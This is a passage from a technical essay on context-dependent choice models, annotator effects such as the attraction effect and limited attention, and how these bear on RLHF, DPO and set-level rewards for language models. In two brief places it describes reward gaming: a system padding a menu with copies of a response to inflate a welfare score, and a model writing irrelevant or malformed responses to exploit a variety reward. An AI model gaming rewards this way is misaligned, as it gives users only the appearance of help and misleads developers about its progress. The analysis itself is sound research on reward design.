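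Choices don't determine the intrinsic utilities, which is a problem for using them as a reward with the context removed. In the hidden-option example, A, B and C can have intrinsic utilities of 0, 0 and 2.30, with A and B each adding 0.41 to the other's utility. Seshadri and colleagues' convention makes the intrinsic utilities sum to zero and does the same for each option's effects on the others. This puts C's intrinsic utility 2.51 above A's instead of 2.30. Both versions predict the same choices from every menu.

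Welfare-based models give each response one utility that doesn't depend on the other options, so a developer can raise B's utility and calculate how A's choice probability changes. The CDM doesn't give B a single utility. An improved version of B is a new alternative with its own pair effects or, in DeepHalo, one with different features. Feng and colleagues define complementarity only for models that turn a list of utilities into choice probabilities, so their definition doesn't strictly apply to the CDM, although regularity still applies.

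Smooth welfare-based models also require symmetric cross-effects, whereas the CDM lets B's effect on A differ from A's effect on B. It can therefore describe a case where an inferior copy helps a thorough summary but loses most of its own share to that summary. However, welfare-based models guarantee that improving a response never makes people less likely to choose it, and DeepHalo's design does not.

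### Fit to real choices

Seshadri and colleagues fitted the CDM to two surveys of travel in the San Francisco Bay Area, one with 5,029 choices about commuting and one with 3,157 about shopping trips. Their test rejected IIA with a p-value of $10^{-7}$. The CDM also predicted held-out choices better than mixtures of softmax rules, which are random utility models.

Zhang and colleagues used the same surveys and a set of hotel bookings, 1,845 for fitting and 465 for testing. The table shows their results converted to the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to people's actual choices in data held out from fitting.

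| Model | Hotel bookings | Shopping trips | Commuting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 46.1% | 17.8% | 38.7% |
| Contextual logit | 46.9% | 20.8% | 44.2% |
| Ordinary neural network | 47.1% | 21.2% | 44.4% |
| DeepHalo | 47.3% | 21.7% | 44.6% |

Most of the gain over softmax comes from letting utilities depend on the menu at all. The ordinary neural network must also do this on these data, although Zhang and colleagues count it among the models without context effects. The models were given only the identity of each alternative, and softmax already allows any fixed utility for each one, so a network could do better only by using the menu. On the shopping trips, a version of DeepHalo limited to the effects of single rivals and pairs of rivals fitted almost as well as the full version.

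A better fit than softmax shows that IIA fails, but near-duplicate options alone could cause that failure. Evidence against regularity requires a comparison with flexible random utility models. Zhang and colleagues make this comparison on two larger datasets that include features. RUMnet, a neural network version of a random utility model, achieved 82% of DeepHalo's improvement over softmax on 81,086 trips in London and 48% on 275,609 hotel searches from Expedia. The rest of DeepHalo's improvement could come from context effects that no random utility model allows, or from DeepHalo being better at using the features.

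The menus in the travel surveys also weren't assigned at random. Someone without a car can't choose to drive, and may also like buses more than car owners do. A context model could then wrongly estimate that removing the option to drive makes buses more attractive relative to cycling, when the difference is between the people choosing.

Seshadri and colleagues also fitted models to 3,355 choices in which people saw three nature photographs and picked the one least like the other two. The CDM easily outperformed the random utility models. But the question makes the answer depend on the menu, since a photograph of a beach stands out among mountains but not among other beaches. Annotators asked to pick the most original of several responses would face the same kind of question, but those asked to pick the best response might not.

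### The attraction effect

Experiments that randomly choose who sees a third option avoid the problem that different kinds of people may face different menus. In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described the best-known result of this kind, the attraction effect. People choose between a target and a competitor, and some also see a decoy that is clearly worse than the target but not clearly worse than the competitor. If the target's share rises when the decoy is present, the choices violate regularity.

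Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found large effects of this kind when gambles were described with numbers. In one experiment, 791 people chose between a 73% chance of winning $12 and a 28% chance of winning $33. Some were also offered a decoy, a 28% chance of winning $30, which is plainly worse than the $33 gamble. When numbers gave the chances of winning, the decoy raised the share of people who chose the $33 gamble (the target) from 21% to 37%. When a shaded wheel showed the chances instead, the target's share with and without the decoy differed by only one percentage point. In another experiment, with 507 people and larger prizes, the decoy raised the target's share from 14% to 28% with numbers, but the difference was only two points with wheels.

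Frederick and colleagues also ran 19 tests with more realistic products, each with 68 to 681 people. Participants tasted drinks, looked at photographs or read the names of brands and films. The table shows six of the tests.

| Target and decoy | People | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy | Decoy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment with a view, and one with a dirty window | 256 | 43% | 48% | 2% |
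| Hotel room, and one with plainer decor | 129 | 70% | 67% | 13% |
| Cherry Kool-Aid, and a diluted version | 256 | 47% | 48% | 8% |
| Grape Kool-Aid, and a diluted version | 260 | 53% | 39% | 6% |
| Volvic spring water, and "Duck Fart" spring water | 241 | 70% | 52% | 2% |
| Tropicana orange juice, and a store brand | 681 | 41% | 39% | 13% |

None of the 19 tests showed a significant attraction effect. The target's share rose in three, stayed the same in two and fell in 14. On average, the decoy took 6.2 percentage points and the target lost 5.9, so almost all of the decoy's share came from the target, as happens with close substitutes.

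The one significant change was for bottled water, where the unappealing second spring water seems to have put people off the first. Frederick and colleagues call this a repulsion effect. It also violates regularity, because the competitor's share rose from 30% to 46% when the decoy was added. But with 19 tests, there is about a 17% chance of at least one result significant at the 1% level even if decoys have no effect.

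One possible reason numbers matter is that they make trade-offs easy to compare. In Frederick and colleagues' illustration, a car that gets 25 miles per gallon costs $25,000, one that gets 35 costs $35,000, and one that gets 36 costs $42,000. Each extra mile per gallon costs $1,000 between the first two cars and $7,000 between the last two, so the third car makes the second look like good value. People can't easily do this calculation with tastes or photographs.

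Yang and Lynn (2014) also had trouble producing the attraction effect. In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, they report that only 11 of 91 attempts, covering 23 types of product, produced reliable effects. If those attempts were independent tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce four or five, so the effect probably exists in some of these settings. Later experiments have found that it can appear, disappear or reverse depending on how people see the information.

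In *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, Simonson replied that such failures are unsurprising. He argued that the effect is often absent when other considerations matter more to people, or when they are unlikely to notice that one option is better than another in every respect. He maintained that well-designed studies often find it, especially when price is one of the attributes.

Some of the realistic tests support this reply. The store-brand juice cost less than the Tropicana, so it was not worse in every respect, and 13% of people chose it. But the reply doesn't explain the results with gambles. People rarely chose the decoy whether they saw numbers or wheels, which suggests that they recognised it as inferior in both cases. In another experiment with 511 people, those who first estimated the chances from the wheels were accurate on average, and there was still no attraction effect.

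These experiments used products and gambles, so applying their results to AI responses is partly guesswork. Annotators usually judge accuracy and clarity by reading, which is closer to tasting a drink than to comparing columns of numbers. If the same pattern holds, an inferior copy of a response would mostly take choices from the original, and an attraction effect would be more likely in an interface that shows numerical scores beside each response.

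### Rational inattention

A new option can also change choices by changing what people find worth checking. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, consider someone who is unsure what each option is worth and can learn more at a cost. The cost is $\lambda$ times the expected reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is higher when more outcomes are possible or they are more evenly likely. The person decides what to learn, then picks the option with the highest expected payoff. If the true payoffs are $v$, the resulting choice probabilities are

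$$P_i(v) = \frac{p_i\, e^{v_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{v_j/\lambda}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the overall probability of choosing option $i$, averaged over all the payoffs the person thinks possible. The person's best plan sets these probabilities to maximise the expected value of $\lambda \log \sum_j p_j e^{v_j/\lambda}$, so adding an option to the menu can change them. Matějka and McKay point out that the new option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen, which no random utility model allows.

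Suppose annotators judge three answers about how to open a damaged file. The right method depends on the file's format, which is equally likely to be X or Y, and checking the format takes effort. Each answer states which format it is for. The table gives the payoffs, and $\lambda$ is 1.

| Answer | Payoff if the format is X | Payoff if the format is Y |
|---|---|---|
| A, a method for X | 0.5 | −2 |
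| B, a method for Y | −2 | 1.5 |
| C, a slow method for both | 0 | 0 |

When only A and C are available, knowing the format isn't worth the effort, and every annotator picks C. Adding B makes checking the format worthwhile, because B is much better than C for format Y. Annotators who check and conclude that the format is X choose A. Their checks are sometimes wrong, so annotators choose A 92% of the time when the format is X and 3% when it is Y. Overall, A's share rises from zero to 47%, although the payoffs of A and C haven't changed. The earlier proof doesn't apply because annotators' mistakes depend on what they decide to check, which depends on the menu.

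This happens only if annotators know something that distinguishes the options before examining them. Matějka and McKay show that if all the options look alike beforehand, every $p_i$ is equal and the formula becomes the softmax rule. If the cost of information also stays the same, adding an option can't make another more likely to be chosen. This could apply to responses shown in random order that annotators can't tell apart until they read them. It wouldn't apply if a heading or opening line reveals what each response recommends.

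Their model also treats duplicates sensibly. Someone who knows that two buses always take equally long can ignore one of them, so adding the second bus doesn't take passengers from the train.

Like other choice models, rational inattention can't be tested in a single situation. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, prove that, for a given set of prior beliefs, it can produce the same choice probabilities as any random utility model with additive noise, if the cost of information takes a suitable form. To distinguish the two, an experimenter has to change people's prior beliefs or the options they are offered.

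### Limited attention in reward learning

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, applies this idea to pairwise comparisons. The log-odds that an annotator prefers one response to another are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward the annotator would see after careful thought, $\beta$ measures how much attention the comparison gets, and $\eta$ covers habits such as preferring the first response shown. Bradley-Terry assumes that $\eta$ is zero and $\beta$ is the same for every pair. Xing presents the formula as a simplification motivated by rational inattention, since the full theory doesn't imply it in general.

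A near-even split of labels could then mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that is hard to spot. Xing proves that pairwise labels alone can't separate reward, attention and habit. Even if attention is known and habit has no effect, halving attention roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which response is better.

Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C equally often, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because C's faults are obvious next to B. The majority prefers the better option in every pair, yet a Bradley-Terry model fit to equal numbers of each comparison gives B a higher reward than A (1.11 versus 0.98, with C set to 0).

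Uneven attention can give the log-odds around a loop of responses a nonzero sum, which no scalar reward can match. Xing looked for this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes, covering 74 pairs of 32 models. No set of scores could match 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, measured as a weighted sum of squares. In simulations where the Bradley-Terry model was true, sampling noise produced 2.5% on average and rarely more than 3.5%.

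The misfit is real but small, roughly 0.001 bits per comparison after correction for noise, and it weakens when ties count as half a win for each model. Xing acknowledges that pooling votes from many people and prompts could produce the same pattern without any lapse of attention. Each vote was also between just two answers, so the data can't reveal complementarity.

Response times could help show whether attention is involved. Xing analysed 31,854 comparisons in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference in closeness was largest. Response time carried some information about the size of that difference, while a single choice carried almost none. A developer testing the effect of showing some annotators a third response could also record how long annotators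 spend reading the original two. That time should rise if the third response works by making closer reading worthwhile.

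## Whether a training objective should include complementarity

Even a model that predicted every effect of the menu on people's choices would not determine what developers should train an AI system to produce. Such a model describes the choices people make, including their mistakes, whereas the training objective influences what the system gives them.

Copying people's choices and maximising their welfare are different objectives even when there are only two responses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people choose by Bradley-Terry, but defines the welfare a deployed system provides to each person as the utility it adds compared with choosing a response by coin toss. Suppose one response is worth one unit more than the other, so people pick it 73% of the time. A system that copied this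 rate would add 0.23 units, while one that always gave the better response would add 0.5. When people disagree, the system that maximises their weighted total welfare always picks the response with the higher weighted average utility.

If including one response in the menu makes annotators choose another more often, the developer also needs to know why, because each explanation calls for a different reward. The effect could come from a bias in how annotators choose, from information the menu gives them, or from the responses being worth more together.

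### Treating the effect as a bias

Suppose adding an inferior copy of a thorough summary to the options makes more annotators choose the thorough summary over a terse one, as in the attraction effect. If this effect is a bias, the developer should include it in the choice model, which has to explain the labels, but leave it out of the reward.

The main argument for leaving complementarity out is that users who receive one summary never see the inferior copy that annotators saw, so the copy can't make that summary more useful to them. A reward that counted the extra choices the copy produced would lead the system to write thorough summaries too often, merely because of the design of the annotation task.

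It is hard to tell which choices reflect what people want. In Frederick and colleagues' experiment, adding a decoy made more people choose the riskier gamble. At least one of the two rates, with or without the decoy, must have been a poor guide to people's preferences, but the choices don't show which. Removing the effect can also require an arbitrary convention, because choices don't determine the intrinsic utilities in a context-dependent model. A developer can instead fit the reward only to choices from a reference menu, such as pairs without inferior copies. This makes explicit the assumption that those choices reflect people's preferences, but the developer still has to justify it.

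### Treating the effect as information

In 1957, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a restaurant customer who chooses chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. This switch to steak violates regularity. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) gives the usual explanation, that the customer infers something about the quality of the other dishes from seeing frog's legs on the menu.

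Amartya Sen called this the epistemic value of a menu. In one of his examples, someone would accept an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but would stay home if the acquaintance also offered cocaine. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, show that the person's preferences need not have changed. The person prefers tea in a home without cocaine to staying home, and staying home to tea in a home with it. Before the cocaine was offered, accepting could have led to either kind of tea, but the offer rules out the better one.

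If a response carries information of this sort, the developer should revise the estimated utilities and use the revised values in every menu. In the earlier example, one response warned that script B deletes the user's files, so B's reward should be lower even when no other response contains the warning. One way to do this is to give all annotators the relevant facts before they choose. Treating the switch away from B as a bias would discard the better-informed labels.

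However, it is easy to claim that a menu carried information. Kalai and colleagues consider a person who switches between several preference orderings depending on the menu. With $N$ alternatives, $N-1$ orderings can explain any pattern of choices, and as $N$ grows, almost all patterns need that many. Nine orderings would therefore explain any choices an annotator made among ten responses. The restaurant example is more convincing because it needs only two orderings and a simple rule for when each applies. The information can also be wrong. If a third response misleads annotators, the choices they made before reading it are the better guide.

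In another of Sen's examples, someone declines the last apple in a basket but takes an apple when there are two. The apple is no better in the second case, but taking it is no longer rude. Bossert and Suzumura handle such cases by listing which choices a norm forbids in each menu, then checking whether the person's choices among the remaining options fit a preference ordering.

Annotation guidelines could have the same effect as manners. Suppose they forbid choosing a response that contains an unsourced figure unless another response gives the same figure. Adding a second response with that figure then lets annotators choose the first. A developer who didn't know the rule might mistake this for a bias. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) argues that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. Likewise,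 annotators' choices can't show on their own whether a developer should keep an effect or remove it.

### Treating the effect as joint value

Two responses can also be worth more together, like a function and its tests, in which case the developer should score the whole set.

A training objective should include complementarity only if users receive the whole set. An annotator who picks a favourite and loses the others gets no benefit from combining them. The value of having A and B together can therefore explain a rise in A's share only if annotators expected to keep using B after choosing A. Even then, choosing a single favourite doesn't measure how much the combination is worth, whereas comparing sets would.

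### Data that could distinguish the explanations

Suppose annotators choose A over C more often when B is also available. The table shows what each explanation predicts in three further tests.

| Test | Bias | Information | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators read B, then choose between A and C without keeping B | A's gain may fade or persist | A's gain persists | A's gain disappears |
| Annotators learn the facts in B first, then choose with or without B on the menu | A still gains from B | A no longer gains from B | A still gains from B |
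| Annotators read B, then choose between A and C and keep B as well | Same result as in the first test | Same result as in the first test | A gains more than in the first test |

The first test can't separate bias from information, because people may still compare A with an inferior copy they have just read. The second test can, because a warning that script B deletes files should have no further effect on annotators who already know this, while an inferior copy should still make the original look good. Joint value would appear as a difference between the first and third tests.

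When the outcomes of responses can be checked, the developer can also see which choices turned out better. If annotators who read the warning end up with working scripts more often, the warning improved their choices.

These tests need even more data than detecting the effect does. To show that a rise from 9.1% to 11.5% disappears once annotators know the facts, the developer has to compare two differences, which takes nearly 5,000 choices in each of four groups. The explanations can also all be partly true, in which case the developer has to estimate how much of the effect each accounts for.

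### Why $w$ may not measure human welfare

The choice welfare function $w$ in a welfare-based model may not be a suitable training objective. Feng and colleagues define $w$ by three formal conditions, none of which requires its inputs to measure what is good for anyone. For the hidden-option model, they suggest interpreting utility as a product's number of positive reviews. Under that interpretation, a seller could raise $w$ by posting fake reviews without improving any product.

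Even if the utilities measure people's interests, the meaning of $w$ depends on what the noise represents. For the three responses about the crashing program, with utilities 2, 1 and 0, the softmax $w$ is 2.41, but the average utility of the responses people choose is 1.58. The noise accounts for the other 0.83. The choices would be the same whether the 9% who choose C have unusual needs that C meets or clicked carelessly. In the first case, they receive that extra value and $w$ is the right measure. In the second, they receive a response worth 0, and 1.58 is the better figure.

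Copies cause a similar problem. Under the softmax rule, a menu with one response of utility 0 has $w = 0$, and a menu with ten copies of that response has $w = 2.30$. A system that maximised $w$ could fill the screen with copies and appear to help as much as one that raised the utility of a single response by 2.30.

### Single responses under a KL penalty

In ordinary RLHF, the developer maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the language model before this stage of training. For a prompt $x$, the objective is

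$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy $\pi$ from the reference policy. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets how much this matters. Raheja and Pochhi give the optimal policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

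Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

This is the representative agent's problem from the theory of welfare-based models, with reward in place of utility and the KL penalty as the regulariser. The penalty is separable because it is a sum of strictly convex terms, one per response. Feng and colleagues' theorem on separable regularisers therefore implies that all responses are substitutes at the exact optimum. Their theorem is about choice models, and its application to training language models is derived here. Differentiating the formula confirms the result. As the reward of response $z$ rises, the probability of any other response $y$ changes at the rate $-\pi^*(y)\,\pi^*(z)/\beta$, which is never positive.

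The result holds whatever data produced the reward. Even if a developer collects choices from triples, models every effect of the menu and removes the biases, improving one response can't make the optimal policy produce another more often if each response still gets one fixed reward. But better data can raise the rewards of two responses at once, just as a review can make buyers think better of two Canon products.

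This restriction seems mostly harmless for a product that shows one answer. The "menu" is everything the language model could write, and the user sees only one item from it. Improving the long answer about databases is no obvious reason to write the brief one more often.

The same conclusion holds for other common penalties. Raheja and Pochhi describe f-divergences, a family of penalties that replace the logarithm with other convex functions. These are also sums with one term per response, so the theorem applies whenever the function is strictly convex. With no penalty, the optimal policy always produces the response with the highest reward, and improving a different response can only displace it.

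Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is designed to reach the same optimum. Solving the formula for the reward gives DPO's implicit reward plus $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is the same for every response to a prompt and so cancels when DPO compares two of them. If DPO fits the Bradley-Terry rewards exactly, its policy is the KL-penalised optimum for those rewards, and all responses are substitutes. If one response's implicit reward rises and the differences among the others stay the same, the others must lose probability, because the probabilities sum to one. But an exact fit may not exist. When every label for a pair favours the same response, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows, so no finite gap is optimal.

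### Why a trained network can behave differently

The derivation assumes that training can adjust each response's probability separately and continues until it reaches the optimum. A language model computes all its probabilities from shared parameters, and developers usually stop training earlier.

Suppose A and B are the brief and long answers recommending the same database, and C recommends a rival. The reference policy produces them 10%, 10% and 80% of the time. All three start with equal rewards, and $\beta$ is 1. B's reward then rises by one. The table compares the exact optimum with one gradient step of size 0.5 on the log-probability of B. The KL penalty doesn't affect the direction of this first step, because its gradient is zero at the reference policy.

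| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10.0% | 10.0% | 80.0% |
| Exact optimum | 8.5% | 23.2% | 68.3% |
| One step, separate parameters | 12.1% | 19.9% | 68.0% |
| One step, with a parameter shared by A and B | 15.6% | 25.7% | 58.8% |

A gains at first even when each response has its own parameter, because the step lowers each rival's parameter in proportion to its probability, so C's falls much further than A's. With more training, A's probability would drop to 8.5%. A shared parameter, which could represent a tendency to recommend that database, makes the initial gain larger because raising it helps both A and B. If the network couldn't distinguish A from B, A would keep gaining from B's improvement however long training lasted.

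DPO can also shift probability to responses that annotators never compared. Its loss depends only on the relative probability of the two responses in a pair, so the loss can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. The lost probability then goes to other responses. Raheja and Pochhi list this problem, called likelihood displacement, among the failures of preference learning and attribute it to limited offline data. They also note that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum and not during training.

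If improving one response makes a trained model write another more often, the cause may be how the network and the optimiser work, so this isn't evidence that the model learned complementarity from annotators.

### Rewards for sets of responses

If several responses really are worth more together, the objective has to score them together. Set reinforcement learning samples $n$ responses to the same prompt and gives the whole set one reward $f$. The developer then maximises

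$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_n \sim \pi}\big[f(x, y_1, \dots, y_n)\big]$$

*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) requires that no fixed reward for single responses could replace $f$. One can always score a response by the average reward of the sets that contain it, but this score changes during training because it depends on the policy's other responses. The separability result therefore no longer applies.

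For example, suppose a policy writes two responses independently. A is a function, B is a set of tests for it, and C is a link to an existing library. The set's reward is the average of the two responses' rewards, plus 1 if one is A and the other is B. The expected reward is then

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) + 2\,\pi(A)\,\pi(B)$$

The last term makes A more valuable when the policy writes B more often. Suppose the reference policy writes A, B and C equally often, $\beta$ is 1, and the rewards of A, B and C are 0, 0 and 2.30. Raising B's reward by 0.69 then raises the optimal probability of A from 9.8% to 10.3%. Without the bonus, the same change would lower it from 8.3% to 7.7%. A set reward can therefore produce complementarity even at the exact optimum of a KL-penalised objective.

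But fewer than 4% of sets would contain both the function and the tests, because the policy draws the two responses independently. Putting both in one response would serve the user better.

Most published set rewards aim for variety, which isn't the same as complementarity. Orney and colleagues use

$$f = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n r(x,y_i)\right) \times \frac{\text{number of distinct strategies}}{n}$$

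where a language model judges which responses use the same strategy. Four correct solutions that share one strategy score $1 \times \tfrac14 = 0.25$. Replacing one of them with a wrong solution that tries a different strategy raises the score to $\tfrac34 \times \tfrac12 = 0.375$. Orney and colleagues want this, because a new strategy may need several attempts before it works.

Researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on maths problems and sampled eight responses to each. They scored sets drawn from the eight, then gave each response credit based on the scores of the sets containing it. They compared this method with GRPO, a common method that rewards each response separately, and with a version of GRPO that adds a diversity bonus for each response. Their main measure was pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of $k$ attempts solves.

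Poly-EPO improved pass@k by up to 20% on the test sets, and its advantage grew with $k$. By 32 attempts, the original model, without this training, had begun to outperform both versions of GRPO. When the most common answer among $k$ attempts was used as the final answer, Poly-EPO matched or beat the other methods, even though its attempts agreed less often.

The comparison with the diversity bonus is especially useful because both methods used the same judge to identify strategies. But Poly-EPO also multiplies reward by diversity, while the other method adds the two, so scoring sets may not explain the whole improvement. The problems had checkable answers, so the experiment doesn't show what people value in a set of responses.

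A reward that counts the distinct strategies in a set of responses makes similar responses closer substitutes, because a second solution with the same strategy doesn't raise the count. A reward of 1 for any set with at least one correct answer has a similar effect, since further correct answers don't increase it. A developer who wanted to reward a function and its tests for working well together would need a different set reward, perhaps one fitted to human comparisons of whole sets.

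A model can also exploit a reward for variety alone by writing irrelevant, malformed or needlessly long responses. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) addresses this by setting a quality threshold for each prompt, based on the scores of five responses from the initial model. Responses below the threshold get no credit for being different. *SPIRAL* (2026) uses a shared reward for each set without measuring diversity separately. Variety need not reduce quality, though. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines a learned measure of diversity with a quality reward and reports that the model's responses also improved in quality.

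### When users see one answer

If a product samples one response and shows it to the user, the user gets no direct benefit from a good set. Training for sets can even slow the improvement of single answers. Suppose a model solves a problem 80% of the time and the objective rewards a set of four if any answer is correct. Orney and colleagues' formula gives a correct answer an advantage (the training signal that makes it more likely) of $0.2^4 = 0.0016$, compared with 0.2 under an ordinary reward for correct answers. The set objective therefore does very little to make correct answers more likely, although a user who sees one answer still gets a wrong one 20% of the time.

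Set rewards can still be useful during training if they help the model discover strategies it would otherwise abandon. They are also useful when the product generates several candidates in the background and shows only the best, as long as it has a good way to choose, such as running tests on code or checking a proof by computer.

A single response can also contain a set of answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains a model to list several distinct candidates in one response and rewards it according to how many are correct. This could suit a question about the cause of a bug, where the user would want to check several possibilities. Because the list is one response, a reward model can score it as a unit, including any extra value its items have together. Under a KL penalty, different lists are still substitutes at the optimum, but the items within a list can be complements.
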